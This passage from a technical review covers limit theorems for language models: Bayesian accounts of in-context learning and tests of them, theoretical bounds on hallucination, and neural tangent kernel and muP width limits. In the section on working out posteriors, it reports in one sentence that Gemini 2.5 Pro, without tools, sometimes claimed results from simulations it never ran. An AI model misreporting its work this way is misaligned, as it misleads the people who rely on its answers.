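A "distinguishability condition" ensures that r is negative in the limit. For each rival concept, the KL divergence between the right concept's predictions and the rival's is summed over the tokens in one example. The condition holds if every rival's sum exceeds an allowance for the unlikely jumps between examples. Longer examples make this easier because they add tokens to the sum without raising the allowance. If the condition holds, the model's top answer converges to the best possible answer as n goes to infinity. For cases where some rivals are too similar to the right concept to meet the condition, Xie and colleagues proved, under further assumptions,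 a bound on the excess error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(example length).

The theorem assumes both perfect training and an unlimited prompt. It doesn't specify how many examples are enough, and it covers only which answer the model ranks first, so the model's probability for that answer could still be wrong.

Xie and colleagues then trained real networks on an artificial corpus of about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. They used small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt (up to 64) and with the length of each example. In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept or when the prompts came from concepts missing from the corpus.

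The networks also differed in ways that a theorem about a perfect fit can't explain. With the smallest vocabulary, transformers with 12 and 16 layers both had a loss of 1.33 on held-out text. Their in-context accuracies were 81% and 85%, a difference within the margin of error. An LSTM with a slightly worse loss, 1.35, reached 96%. Models that fit p exactly would all make the same predictions, but models with nearly equal average loss can differ greatly on prompts, which are rare under p.

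### The martingale property

A coin example leads to a test for real models. Suppose a coin's chance of heads has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, the Bayesian probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After three heads and one tail, the forecast is 4/6, or 2/3.

After one more flip the forecast will be 5/7 if the coin lands heads and 4/7 if it lands tails. Since the current probability of heads is 2/3, the expected next forecast is

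2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21 = 2/3

which is the same as the current forecast. This is the martingale property. A Bayesian expects to change their forecast but can't predict in which direction, because if they could, they should have moved it already.

The property holds for every prior over the coin's bias, so researchers can test for it without knowing the model's prior. They have the model generate further flips, add these to the prompt, and check whether its forecasts drift on average. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so the forecasts should not drift. The test assumes that the order of the flips doesn't matter. Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, forecasts that don't depend on order are the same as those of a Bayesian who thinks the flips are independent given some unknown bias.

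### Tests on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model 50 flips of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, had it generate 25 or 100 more, and compared the results with the range an exact Bayesian model would produce. Most models stayed within the range over 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but departures were more common over 100. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other versions of the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a toy medical task about a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

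That conclusion is right for exact Bayesian updating, but a long run is a severe test of an approximation because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small chances of error accumulate. If a model makes an error on 1% of the flips it generates, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. The largest GPT-3 model did better on coin flips than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, possibly because OpenAI had trained the newer models to follow instructions. If so, post-training had moved them away from the text distribution that the Bayesian argument is about.

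Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found a drift at the start of the sequence instead. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. Its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Starting the prompt with five independently sampled answers removed most of the drift. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

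Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) compared models' forecasts of coin flips directly with the Bayesian answer in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. Every model they tested initially favoured heads. Models without instruction training generally kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80% even when told that the coin was biased. Showing them flips worked better. Three flips helped significantly, but even 100 did not bring the forecasts all the way to the right value.

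The models also gave recent flips more weight than older ones. Gupta and colleagues could match this behaviour, in some cases almost perfectly, by multiplying the running counts of heads and tails by a constant below 1 before adding each new flip. If the constant were 0.9, for example, the total weight of all past flips would never exceed that of ten new ones. Forecasts for a fair coin would then keep varying around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, however long the prompt became. A model like this never reaches the limit of many examples. Discounting old flips makes sense if the coin's bias might change, though, as it did in this experiment, from 75% heads to 25% halfway through.

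Larger models are not reliably closer to the Bayesian forecast. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips to seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters and compared their forecasts with the formula for a uniform prior. Smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%. Larger models distinguished the coins better, but their forecasts were often closer to 0 or 100% than the evidence justified.

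The best evidence for an approximate Bayesian process comes from the networks' internal activity. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models with data from 40 hidden Markov models, the same kind of process as in the 2021 theorem. A linear formula recovered the posterior over the hidden states from the models' internal activity, with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99 depending on the model and the process. Interventions on this part of the activity kept predictions about as good as those of the untouched model, while control interventions made them much worse, which suggests that the models use this information.

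### Working out the posterior in writing

Models do far better when they can reason in writing before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented a task in which a model has to identify a protein from experimental results. The prompt gave the prior over eight protein classes and the exact probabilities linking classes to results, so the posterior could be calculated. Without reasoning, all five models fell behind an ideal Bayesian experimenter, eventually giving the correct class over 30 percentage points less probability on average than the ideal experimenter did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and one of them, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, matched the ideal experimenter.

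In a harder version, the posterior had no exact formula and required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation but, without tools, sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal.

These results are useful to anyone who needs a correct posterior, but they give little support to the theorem. According to the theorem, Bayesian predictions come from matching the corpus, and a model can make them without knowing Bayes' rule. Here the models knew the rule and applied it to probabilities they were given. Their coherence was also mostly limited to a single conversation. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related forecasts in separate conversations, the answers usually broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the cases, for example by giving a film a higher chance of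 scoring at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. Within one conversation, Gemma 4 broke the rules in only one of 30 cases.

Further training can also improve models' answers when they respond without reasoning. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model recommends one of three flights after seeing which flights the user chose in earlier rounds. Before training on this task, Gemma 2 agreed with an ideal Bayesian adviser at close to the chance rate of one in three. Training on users' true choices raised agreement to 69%, and training on the Bayesian adviser's recommendations raised it to 84%.

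With unlimited data, the two kinds of training should give much the same results, because the best way to predict users' choices is to use the posterior over their preferences. The model probably learned more per example from the Bayesian recommendations because they depend only on evidence it has been given, whereas a user's true choice also reflects preferences that the model can't yet infer. A theorem about the limit would not show this 15-point difference.

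### When falling short of the ideal is useful

In all these tests, predictions closer to the Bayesian answer counted as better. Experiments on small transformers show that whether they are better depends on the prior. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict a number from eight inputs. Each task had its own hidden weights for the inputs, and the prompt gave up to 16 noisy examples. The training set contained a limited number of tasks, so the predictor with the lowest possible training loss was a Bayesian one whose prior gave all other tasks zero probability.

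That belief hurts predictions on new tasks. Suppose there is one input, the training tasks had slopes of 1 and 3, and a user's examples come from a line with slope 2.5. As examples accumulate, the ideal predictor for the training set assigns a probability approaching 1 to slope 3. Ridge regression, which is Bayesian with a bell-curve prior over all slopes, converges to 2.5.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the Bayesian predictor whose prior contained only those tasks (the memorising predictor). With more tasks, they did better than that predictor on new tasks but had a higher loss on the training tasks. The effect of more training data per task changed at a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Below the threshold, more data generally brought the transformers closer to the memorising predictor, and above it, closer to ridge regression.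 In a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and training for four times as long did not change it.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that longer training can destroy in-context learning. They trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt included labelled examples of the character to be identified, and each character kept the same label throughout training. A transformer could therefore either copy the label from the prompt or memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters. To see which it was doing, they tested it on prompts with new, randomly assigned labels.

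The ability to use the prompt appeared, peaked and then faded while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same set-up did not show the decline because training stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Deeper networks did not prevent the decline. Training on more characters slowed it, and a penalty on large parameters seemed to stop it.

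Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer an explanation for both results. They compare a memorising predictor, whose prior covers only the training tasks, with a generalising predictor, whose prior covers the whole distribution that those tasks came from. In their account, a partly trained transformer predicts like a weighted average of the two. The log odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

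γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, then raised these sizes to a fitted power, β. Early in training the penalty dominates and the transformer generalises. The advantage in loss builds up with more steps, and eventually the transformer memorises. A larger number of tasks delays the change by making memorisation more complex and its advantage smaller.

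With only α, β and γ fitted to each setting, the formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs, even in conditions not used for fitting. The mean R² was 0.97 in linear regression. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represents with a lower β.

This account conflicts with the claim that above a threshold, more training only improves generalisation. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorisation even with many tasks. Under their formula, the model switches to memorisation when N reaches (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)). If α is 0.5, halving the loss advantage ΔL quadruples the wait, so an apparent threshold could be a delay longer than any experiment. The order of limits then determines the result. Unlimited training on a fixed set of tasks ends in memorisation, but if the number of tasks goes to infinity first, the transformer generalises. It isn't clear which limit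 better describes a real language model, because nobody knows how to divide a web corpus into tasks and count them.

### Description, approximation or standard?

In one sense every language model is Bayesian, because its next-token probabilities are the conditional probabilities of a distribution over whole strings. A model that gives high probability to alternating heads and tails fails the coin test, but its predictions are still Bayesian under a prior that favours alternation. The claim that a model is Bayesian therefore has no content until the prior is specified, so Wurgaft and colleagues prefer to ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. For example, the behaviour that Raventós and colleagues call non-Bayesian is optimal for a prior over all tasks.

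*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) points out that finite data cannot refute the hypothesis that a model has "some proper prior" unless there is a bound on how much the prior penalises the truth or on how slowly the model converges. A model whose prior gives the true hypothesis a probability of e^−1,000,000 will still converge to the truth, but only after about a million nats of evidence for it.

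Once the prior is fixed, the coin experiments show that the Bayesian limit doesn't exactly describe the models tested. It works better as an approximation, and its error can be measured. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's in-context error into a "Bayes gap", the difference between the model and the ideal predictor, and a posterior variance that even the ideal predictor can't avoid.

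For the coin with three heads and one tail, the posterior variance is about 0.032. A model whose forecast is off by 5 percentage points adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the expected squared error, making it only 8% worse than the ideal. After 100 flips with 75 heads, the posterior variance falls to 0.0018, and the same 5-point mistake more than doubles the expected squared error. A crude approximation is therefore almost as good as exact Bayesian inference when there are few examples. The Bayesian account requires the most accuracy in the theorem's limit of many examples, and the models that discount old flips or overshoot are not accurate enough there.

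For most of what people ask chatbots, nobody can write down the right prior or, therefore, calculate the Bayes gap. The posterior is at most a standard for what a good answer would take into account in these cases. This standard gives some reason to expect that relevant examples will help, but it doesn't justify treating a model's stated 70% as a posterior probability without checking its forecasts on similar questions.

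## False statements: a theorem about the limit and a bound for finite models

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, an error researchers call hallucination. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

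Theorists have studied such errors in two ways. In research on "generation in the limit", they ask whether a learner with an endless supply of valid examples can eventually stop producing invalid ones. In research on calibration, they derive a minimum error rate for a model trained on a fixed number of examples.

### Identifying a language from examples

In the theory of learning in the limit, a language is any set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences. Mark Gold described the basic problem in 1967 as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language K from a list that the learner knows, then presents strings from K one at a time. It can present them in any order, but every string in K must eventually appear. After each string, the learner guesses which language on the list is K. It identifies K in the limit if all its guesses are right from some step on. The learner never sees examples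 of invalid strings or finds out whether a guess was right.

Gold proved that identification is impossible even for some simple families of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, illustrate this with sequences of evenly spaced integers, some with a starting point and others infinite in both directions. The adversary presents −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "every integer from −1 up". If the learner never makes that guess, the adversary continues forever and the learner fails on that language. If the learner does, the adversary presents −2 and continues upward until the learner guesses "every integer from −2 up", then presents −3, and so on. If this process never stops, the adversary presents every integer and the learner guesses wrong infinitely many times.

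In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that identification is possible exactly when each language on the list has a finite "telltale" set of strings that no smaller language inside that language fully contains. In this example, the language of all integers has no telltale, because any finite set of integers is also contained in a sequence that starts at the set's smallest member.

### Generating without identifying

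Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task so that the learner only has to output a string from K that it hasn't seen, rather than name K. They proved that a single algorithm can do this in the limit for every countable list of infinite languages, meaning any list whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Suppose each language on the list consists of the positive multiples of some number k, and the learner has seen 12, 18 and 30. The largest number that divides all three is 6, so k must be 1, 2, 3 or 6. Multiples of 6 are valid in all four cases, so the learner can safely output 24 or 36 without knowing k. An output of 20 would be an error if k were 3 or 6.

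In this family the learner could also identify k eventually, by always guessing the largest number that divides every number in the sample, although it could never confirm that a guess was final. For sequences of evenly spaced integers, identification is impossible but generation is still easy. A learner given 5 and 8 can output 11, 14 and 17, because any such sequence that contains 5 and 8 also contains those numbers.

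Other lists are harder because the languages that fit the sample may have no further strings in common. At step t, the general method takes the first t languages on the list and discards any that don't contain every string in the sample. It marks a remaining language as "critical" if every remaining language before it on the list contains it. It then outputs a new string from the last critical language.

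This works because each language before K that doesn't contain all of K eventually drops out, when the adversary presents a string it lacks. From then on, K is critical, and any critical language after K on the list lies inside K. So once the method has also reached K's place on the list, every output is valid.

The number of steps before that point is finite but has no general upper bound, and the learner can't tell when it has reached it. A learner could satisfy the theorem and still make errors on every corpus anyone will ever collect, like the estimator that outputs 17 until it has 10^100 observations.

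### Validity and breadth

The method keeps its output valid by restricting it. If k is 2 in the example, the multiples of 6 make up only a third of K. A learner that output every even number would have full breadth in that case, but two-thirds of its output would be invalid if k were 6. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the learner's early errors to hallucination and its later restricted output to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow part of the range it should cover.

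Some loss of breadth is unavoidable. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas that no algorithm can in general converge to generating all the unseen strings of K, even if the examples arrive at random instead of from an adversary. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi and Wei, 2026), the best breadth a learner can guarantee for every countable list is 1/2.

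Panigrahi and Wei also study learners that keep making errors forever at a limited rate, which is a more realistic picture of language models. Countable lists don't require endless errors, since they can be learned with finitely many. For uncountable lists, they found a strict hierarchy in which some lists are learnable only at higher error rates.

### How many examples are enough?

If the list of languages is finite, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some fixed number of examples is enough, whichever language is K and whatever order the examples come in. Arenas and colleagues asked how large that number is, which depends on how many strings the languages share.

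One of their constructions uses strings of numbered symbols, say 1 to 20. In language A, each odd-numbered symbol appears at most once and each even-numbered symbol at least once. In language B it is the other way round. Both languages are infinite, and the strings they share are those in which every symbol appears exactly once. There are 20! of these, about 2.4 × 10^18, which is more than a million times the number of tokens Chinchilla was trained on. A learner that has seen all of them, and nothing else, still cannot safely output a new string, since any new string belongs to at most one of the two languages.

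For context-free languages, whose grammars can describe nested structures such as matched brackets, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient number of examples for every pair of grammars. Arenas and colleagues show how to turn any computer program into two grammars that share exactly 2^t strings if the program stops after t steps. Such an algorithm would therefore reveal whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. Each pair of infinite context-free languages has some sufficient number, but across all pairs these numbers grow faster than every computable function of the grammars' size.

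Regular languages, a simpler class, have a computable bound, but it can be enormous. In one construction with four languages, 2^(n^4) examples are not enough, although the descriptions of the languages grow only modestly with n. At n = 10, that number of examples is about 10^3,010.

These are worst cases. Arenas and colleagues suggest that generation may be feasible in practice if the languages models encounter have only small finite overlaps. Nobody can calculate those overlaps for web text, because the list of candidate languages is unknown.

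### Avoiding harmful strings

Requiring a learner to avoid harmful output makes the problem harder. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) consider a learner that sees labelled examples from two languages that may overlap, K and a harmful language H. The learner must eventually output only new strings that are in K but not in H. If there are only finitely many such strings, the learner must eventually output a special symbol instead.

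Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that this task is at least as hard as identification, and so impossible in general. Their argument uses a safe generator to compare candidate languages. An algorithm can ask the generator for strings that are in one candidate but not in another, and the generator can find none if the second contains the first. The algorithm could use these responses to order the candidates by containment and guess the smallest one that fits the sample. This would solve Gold's problem, which is hard because the learner can't rule out languages that are too large.

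The task becomes possible if every candidate for K has infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H. The learner can then combine a cautious guess at K with the largest plausible H. Anastasopoulos and colleagues informally suggest that a very broad definition of harm can make safe generation intractable, while under narrow definitions it is achievable in principle, though not necessarily by an efficient algorithm. Their impossibility result applies when the learner must make no errors after some point, even against the worst possible adversary. A filter that blocks all but one in a million harmful outputs would fail that standard but still be very useful.

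### What generation in the limit implies for real models

Kleinberg and Mullainathan make modest claims about real models. They argue that statistical patterns aren't fundamentally necessary, because generation is possible even against an adversary, but they do not question the use of such patterns in training. They see only a high-level resemblance between their algorithm and practical training, in that both keep refining a guess as examples arrive. They use hallucination as an analogy, and their theorem gives no error rate for any model.

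The theorem also doesn't cover facts like birthdays. For an endless series of people with random birthdays, each possible assignment of dates to people gives a different language of true statements, and there are too many of these languages to put in a numbered list. No learner could succeed here anyway, because however many birthdays it has seen, its guess for the next person is right with probability 1/365. A theory of this kind of error has to start from what is missing from the data.

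### Facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala developed such a theory in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It applies to "arbitrary" facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977. In contrast, 572 < 120,523 is a "systematic" fact, which a model can get right by learning how numbers work. The theory does not explain errors on systematic facts.

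For arbitrary facts, the important quantity is the missing mass, the probability that a fresh example involves a fact absent from the training data. Nobody can observe this directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If we remove one training example at random, its fact is absent from the rest only if it appeared exactly once in the full set. The share of training examples whose fact appears only once is therefore a good estimate of the missing mass.

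This rate is a share of examples, not of distinct facts. Suppose a corpus has 100 million statements of birthdays, of which 20 million are about people mentioned once and 80 million are about 4 million people mentioned 20 times each. Then 83% of the people appear only once, but the rate is 20 million out of 100 million, or 20%.

### Deriving the lower bound

Kalai and Vempala's original bound applies to text that a model generates without a prompt. At 99% confidence, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays, with 364 false dates for each true one, the subtracted term is 0.82, which makes the bound useless. The bound is useful for facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that covers answers to questions, including "I don't know", and works for birthdays.

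Their argument begins by using the language model as a judge of answers. Suppose for simplicity that the training text is free of errors and always gives a date when asked for a birthday. Call an answer "favoured" if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. Let δ be the difference between how often the model gives favoured answers and how often those same answers occur in the true distribution p. The model's errors then have two sources:

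- Each favoured false date has a probability of more than 1/364. If the model favours some fraction of the 364 false dates, it gives one of them with at least that probability.
- The model must give unfavoured answers about as often as they occur under p, to within δ. Only two unfavoured answers can be free of error, the true date and "I don't know", and together they have a probability of at most 2/364. The rest are false dates.

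Adding these up gives

error rate ≥ (share of false dates favoured) + (share of true dates not favoured) − 2/364 − δ

where the shares are averages over questions. Now take a person who is absent from the training data. If the model favours j of the 365 dates, the true date is among them with probability j/365, so it is not favoured with probability 1 − j/365. The expected share of false dates favoured is j/365. The sum is 1 for every j, so no way of choosing the favoured dates helps. Each question about an absent person therefore adds a full error on average, before the subtractions, and the total is at least the missing mass.

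Putting in the estimate of the missing mass adds an allowance for sampling error. With N training examples, of which a share s concern facts seen once, the final bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. This is a finite-sample guarantee, though it is a guarantee of errors, unlike the upper bounds on prediction error that learning theorists usually seek.

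For the corpus of 100 million statements, the terms are:

| Term | Value | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples with a fact seen once | 0.200 | The corpus |
| 2/364 | 0.005 | The number of possible wrong answers |
| Sampling allowance | 0.015 | The size of the corpus |
| δ | Varies | The trained model |

The model's error rate on birthdays is therefore at least 18%, minus δ. Only δ depends on how well the developer trained the model, so a bigger network or a better optimiser leaves the other terms unchanged. The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm with δ = 0 whose error rate here would be at most 20.1%. The bound is weaker for a smaller corpus, and in the 20% case it drops to zero below about 330,000 examples.

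A model could memorise the birthdays of everyone mentioned once and still get 20% of questions wrong, because those birthdays only indicate how many questions will be about people absent from the training text. The 20% figure also depends on users asking about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. If they ask more about obscure people, the error rate will be higher.

### Why convergence isn't necessary

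The bound is informative only if δ is small, which is a much weaker condition than the model being close to p. Suppose a developer multiplies the probabilities of all favoured answers by a number s, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the expected loss is the model's total probability for favoured answers minus their total probability under p. The size of that slope is δ. If δ isn't zero, changing s would lower the loss, so an easy improvement remains after training.

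The best choice of s lowers the loss by at least 2δ² nats per answer. For δ = 0.1, that is at least 0.02 nats, which training could recover without the model learning any new facts. Kalai and colleagues conclude that ordinary pretraining should produce a small δ in any model flexible enough to make such an adjustment. Their argument is about what training tends to do, and they don't prove it for any particular network.

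A model can have δ = 0 without having learned any of the answers. If it gives each of the 365 dates equal probability, none is above 1/364, so the model favours no dates and δ is 0, yet 364 in every 365 of its answers are wrong. Closeness to p would be weak evidence that δ is small. By Pinsker's inequality, an excess loss of 0.25 nats on an answer guarantees only that δ is at most 0.35, and a value that high would cancel the bound in the 20% case.

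A model that matched p exactly would never state a falsehood if its training data were error-free, but Kalai and colleagues note that reaching this limit would take a prohibitive amount of data. Models may also approach it slowly. Many kinds of data have a few very common items and a great many rare ones, and Kalai and Vempala point out that the share of items seen once in such data often stays roughly constant as the dataset grows.

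### Errors with other causes

Some well-known hallucinations don't fit this explanation. Chatbots have invented academic references and court cases, and one court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting research with made-up cases. A published article is usually listed many times on the web, in its author's CV and in several indexes, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala conclude that inventing references is not statistically necessary, and suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

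Kalai and colleagues extend their bound to models that can't represent the right answer. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, uses only "out of" to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". If the two prompts are equally common and the choices are "her mind" and "his mind", the model must get at least half of its answers wrong. The model family is misspecified, so a better family would help but more data wouldn't.

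### Post-training and calibration

In this theory, calibration is about how often a model generates statements, whereas it usually refers to how often a model's stated probabilities are right. The difference matters most for a model that admits ignorance. Post-training could teach the model from the 20% example to give the birthdays it has seen and otherwise say "I don't know". All of its answers would then be favoured ones, but the training text gives a date in the 20% of cases where the model declines. So δ would be 0.2, which cancels the bound, and the model would make no errors. The model has to stop imitating the training text to avoid hallucinating, but if someone asks how confident it is in each date it gives, its stated probabilities can still be perfectly calibrated.

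The evidence on how post-training affects calibration is limited and fairly old. The 2023 and 2025 papers both rely on charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. Afterwards, the match was clearly worse. Kalai and Vempala connect this to the drop in hallucinations that post-training also produced, as their theory would suggest. But the charts cover only four-option questions, so they don't measure δ for open-ended text, and a single model from 2023 is weak evidence about current ones.

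Poor calibration doesn't reduce errors by itself. Subtracting a larger δ only lowers the minimum, and the actual error rate can stay the same or rise. Differentially private training limits how much any single training example can influence a model. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that the resulting miscalibration increased hallucinations. The same paper cites work by Miao and Kearns in which deliberate miscalibration reduced hallucinations by up to 40%. They gave extra weight to selected training examples so that the model put more probability on facts it was confident about.

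Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training largely because of how developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. They propose telling models to answer only if their confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. The birthday guess then has an expected score of about −9, while an answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5.

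### Is hallucination inevitable?

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues limit the claim of inevitability to base models, which have only been through pretraining. As a counterexample for models in general, they describe a system that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it lacks most of a language model's abilities. The bound applies only partly to a chatbot that looks facts up, because the missing mass then depends on its sources as well as its training data.

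However, giving up calibration doesn't prevent false statements if the model keeps making new claims about arbitrary facts. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it outputs a statement absent from its training data. They assume that true statements are rare and that the training data doesn't help distinguish unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. If at most one in a thousand unseen statements can be true, then with 95% probability at least 98% of the model's new statements are false, whether or not it is calibrated. A model that spreads its guesses widely mostly produces falsehoods, and one that concentrates on a few statements has no basis for choosing the true ones. More training data doesn't weaken this bound unless it lowers the innovation rate.

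Das and Srivastava tested the relationship on simple models that predict each word from the one to six words before it, trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. They had people and four language models judge whether each new output could pass as a review. The failure rate closely tracked the innovation rate. Such models have little ability to generalise, though, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

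The theory also counts every statement outside the source distribution as a hallucination, even if it is true. It excludes any fact that a model could work out, such as a new sum or proof, though a correct one would be an innovation in the ordinary sense. Das and Srivastava add that checking a model's outputs and retraining it on the results could reduce hallucination without ending innovation. Gold's learner and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's never get such feedback either.

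## Infinite width and infinite data: two limit theories of neural networks

The theorems discussed so far treat a language model as a rule for assigning probabilities, and they depend very little on its internal structure. Two other bodies of theory start from the parameters of a neural network. One fixes the training data and lets every layer become infinitely wide, while the other fixes the network and gives it infinitely many examples. Developers usually enlarge the model and the corpus together rather than holding either fixed (Chinchilla, for example, was trained on 20 tokens per parameter). Either limit can model a real network, but the two lead to different predictions about it.

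### The neural tangent kernel

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and the width of a layer is the number of units in it. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly moving each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A step that changes the output for one input, x′, also changes the output for other inputs. For small steps, the effect on the output for x is proportional to

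K(x, x′) = sum over all parameters θ of ∂f(x)/∂θ × ∂f(x′)/∂θ

where f(x) is the network's output. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave this quantity its name. In an ordinary network it depends on the random starting parameters, and it changes during training because the derivatives change. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed function. This function depends only on the network's depth, the type of unit and the spread of the starting parameters. They also proved that in this limit the kernel stays constant throughout training.

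A toy network shows why. Let its output be

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ) × x / √n

where the parameters start as random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1, the kernel is the average of u² + v² over the n units, which is close to 2. A gradient step that raises the output by 1 changes each u by v/(2√n) and each v by u/(2√n). With 10,000 units, each parameter moves by only 0.5% of its partner's value. The output still rises by 1, because 10,000 tiny changes all push it the same way. But the kernel changes by only around 0.01%, so the next step has almost exactly the same effect as the first.

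A network with a constant kernel behaves as if it were linear in its parameters. Its output is the starting output plus a sum of the parameter changes multiplied by fixed coefficients. For training on squared error, this gives a formula for the whole course of training. The error splits into components, and a component with eigenvalue κ shrinks in proportion to e^(−κt), where t is training time. At t = 5, a component with κ = 1 has shrunk to 0.7% of its original size, while one with κ = 0.01 is still at 95%. Jacot and colleagues saw this as a theoretical reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slow components.

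The drawback of this simplicity is that the network does not learn features, the internal quantities it computes from its input, such as whether a bracket is still open. The activity of each hidden unit barely changes during training, so the features remain those of a random network. Training only affects how the network uses them, through many tiny coordinated changes.

Real language models do learn features. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B handles nested brackets. They fitted a linear formula to predict the distance back to the most recent unmatched opening bracket from the model's internal activity. The formula explained 3% of the variance before training and 68% after. In the kernel limit, a formula fitted to the same examples would do no better after training than before.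 Random features can still be useful, since an early layer of the untrained network allowed a good estimate of how deeply the brackets were nested (R² of 0.86).

The theorem also keeps the depth and the training time fixed while the width goes to infinity. According to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), the limiting kernel can become singular as depth grows, so some components of the error never shrink and training fails. The limit can still be accurate for the right kind of network. In experiments on artificial data and handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that wide networks behaved much as the limit predicts.

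### A width limit that keeps feature learning

Whether features freeze depends on how the network's scale and learning rate (the size of each training step) change with width. If we divide the toy network's output by n instead of √n and make the learning rate n times larger, a step that raises the output by 1 changes each u by half of v and each v by half of u, whatever the width. The average of u² + v² rises from 2 to 2.5, so the network responds differently to the next step, even at infinite width.

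This is a simplified version of the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021. μP specifies how each layer's starting parameters and learning rate should depend on width so that every layer keeps learning features as the width goes to infinity.

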